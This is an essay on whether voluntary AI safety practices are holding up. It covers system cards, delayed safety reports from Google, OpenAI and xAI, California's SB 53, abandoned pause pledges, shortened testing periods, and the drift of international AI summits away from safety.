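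Now that frontier safety policies are codified in California law, large developers would still have to publish plans there even if every company lost interest in them. The law does much more to ensure that a plan exists than to preserve the parts that might hold back a product.

### Testing before release and the system card

By 2024 most leading developers tested new models for dangerous capabilities before release and published the results in a system card, a report on what a model can do and how the company has limited the risks. OpenAI had published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. No American law required these reports until 2026. The practice depended on companies expecting it of one another, so political scientists would call it a norm.

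Companies often break norms without destroying them. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that the response to a violation decides whether a norm lasts. If nobody punishes the first violators, others copy them, and compliance can collapse. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argued in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) that disputes about whether a norm applies in a particular case can leave it intact, and may even strengthen it by making it clearer. A norm is in more danger when people reject its purpose.

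In spring and summer 2025, three of the world's leading AI developers released models without publishing a system card at the time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in late August. These releases gave observers reason to worry that developers would follow one another in abandoning the practice.

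None of the three argued that companies should stop publishing safety reports. Google and OpenAI disputed only whether the norm covered a particular model, which threatens the norm less than rejecting it would. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August of breaking its Seoul promise. Neither company suffered much more than embarrassment, but both eventually published. Developers were still issuing detailed reports in 2026, including some in which OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged flaws that UK AISI had found.

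The norm then gained legal backing. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. People still disagree about what the rules require. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Such a dispute can be useful if it leads to clearer wording.

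The promise to pause has fared worse on both tests. Anthropic rejected the idea itself when it decided that one company should not commit to stopping while others continued. Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not defend the promise against Anthropic's argument, and OpenAI already had an exception for when rivals are careless. Because the company that started the practice gave it up for reasons its competitors share, this loss looks much more permanent than a late report.

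Companies can also keep up a shared practice, such as publishing system cards, while doing less of the work behind it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. A system card based on a few days of work can look much like one based on several months, so counting published cards would not reveal the difference. Outside testers can help. NIST reported in March 2026 that some of CAISI's agreements give it access to models before and after release and waive the developer's terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. CAISI shares the results confidentially with the developer, which can use them to fix flaws, but the public cannot compare the results with the system card.

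### The summits changed their subject

International summits helped create several of these practices, but their focus later shifted to other subjects. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration at the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, but it still produced the companies' promise to publish safety policies.

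The Paris summit in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit. France used it to attract investment, and the summit's closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this was the more dangerous kind of challenge, because he rejected the original purpose of the meetings. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. Britain's reasons were nearly the opposite of Vance's, as its government thought the text did too little to address national security.

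India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes. AI companies made new voluntary promises there, but these concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The United States and Britain endorsed the summit's declaration this time, which was probably easier because it required little of them.

This change partly reflects who attended. Many governments have no leading AI developer to supervise, and access to the technology matters more to them than the distant possibility that it will help someone build a weapon. Critics had also attacked the Bletchley summit for neglecting harms AI was already causing. A wider agenda brings in more countries, but a summit lasts only a few days, and time spent on jobs, languages and energy leaves ministers less time for dangerous capabilities.

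Some work begun at Bletchley has continued outside the main agenda, including the network of testing institutes. Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his team published its second full edition shortly before the New Delhi summit. Specialists in both groups can keep working whatever the summit is called, but they cannot make companies promise anything. Heads of government obtained the Seoul commitments partly because companies wanted to please them in public. Neither of the next two summits used this leverage to get stronger promises on severe risks, but Switzerland could try again when it hosts the next one, due in 2027.
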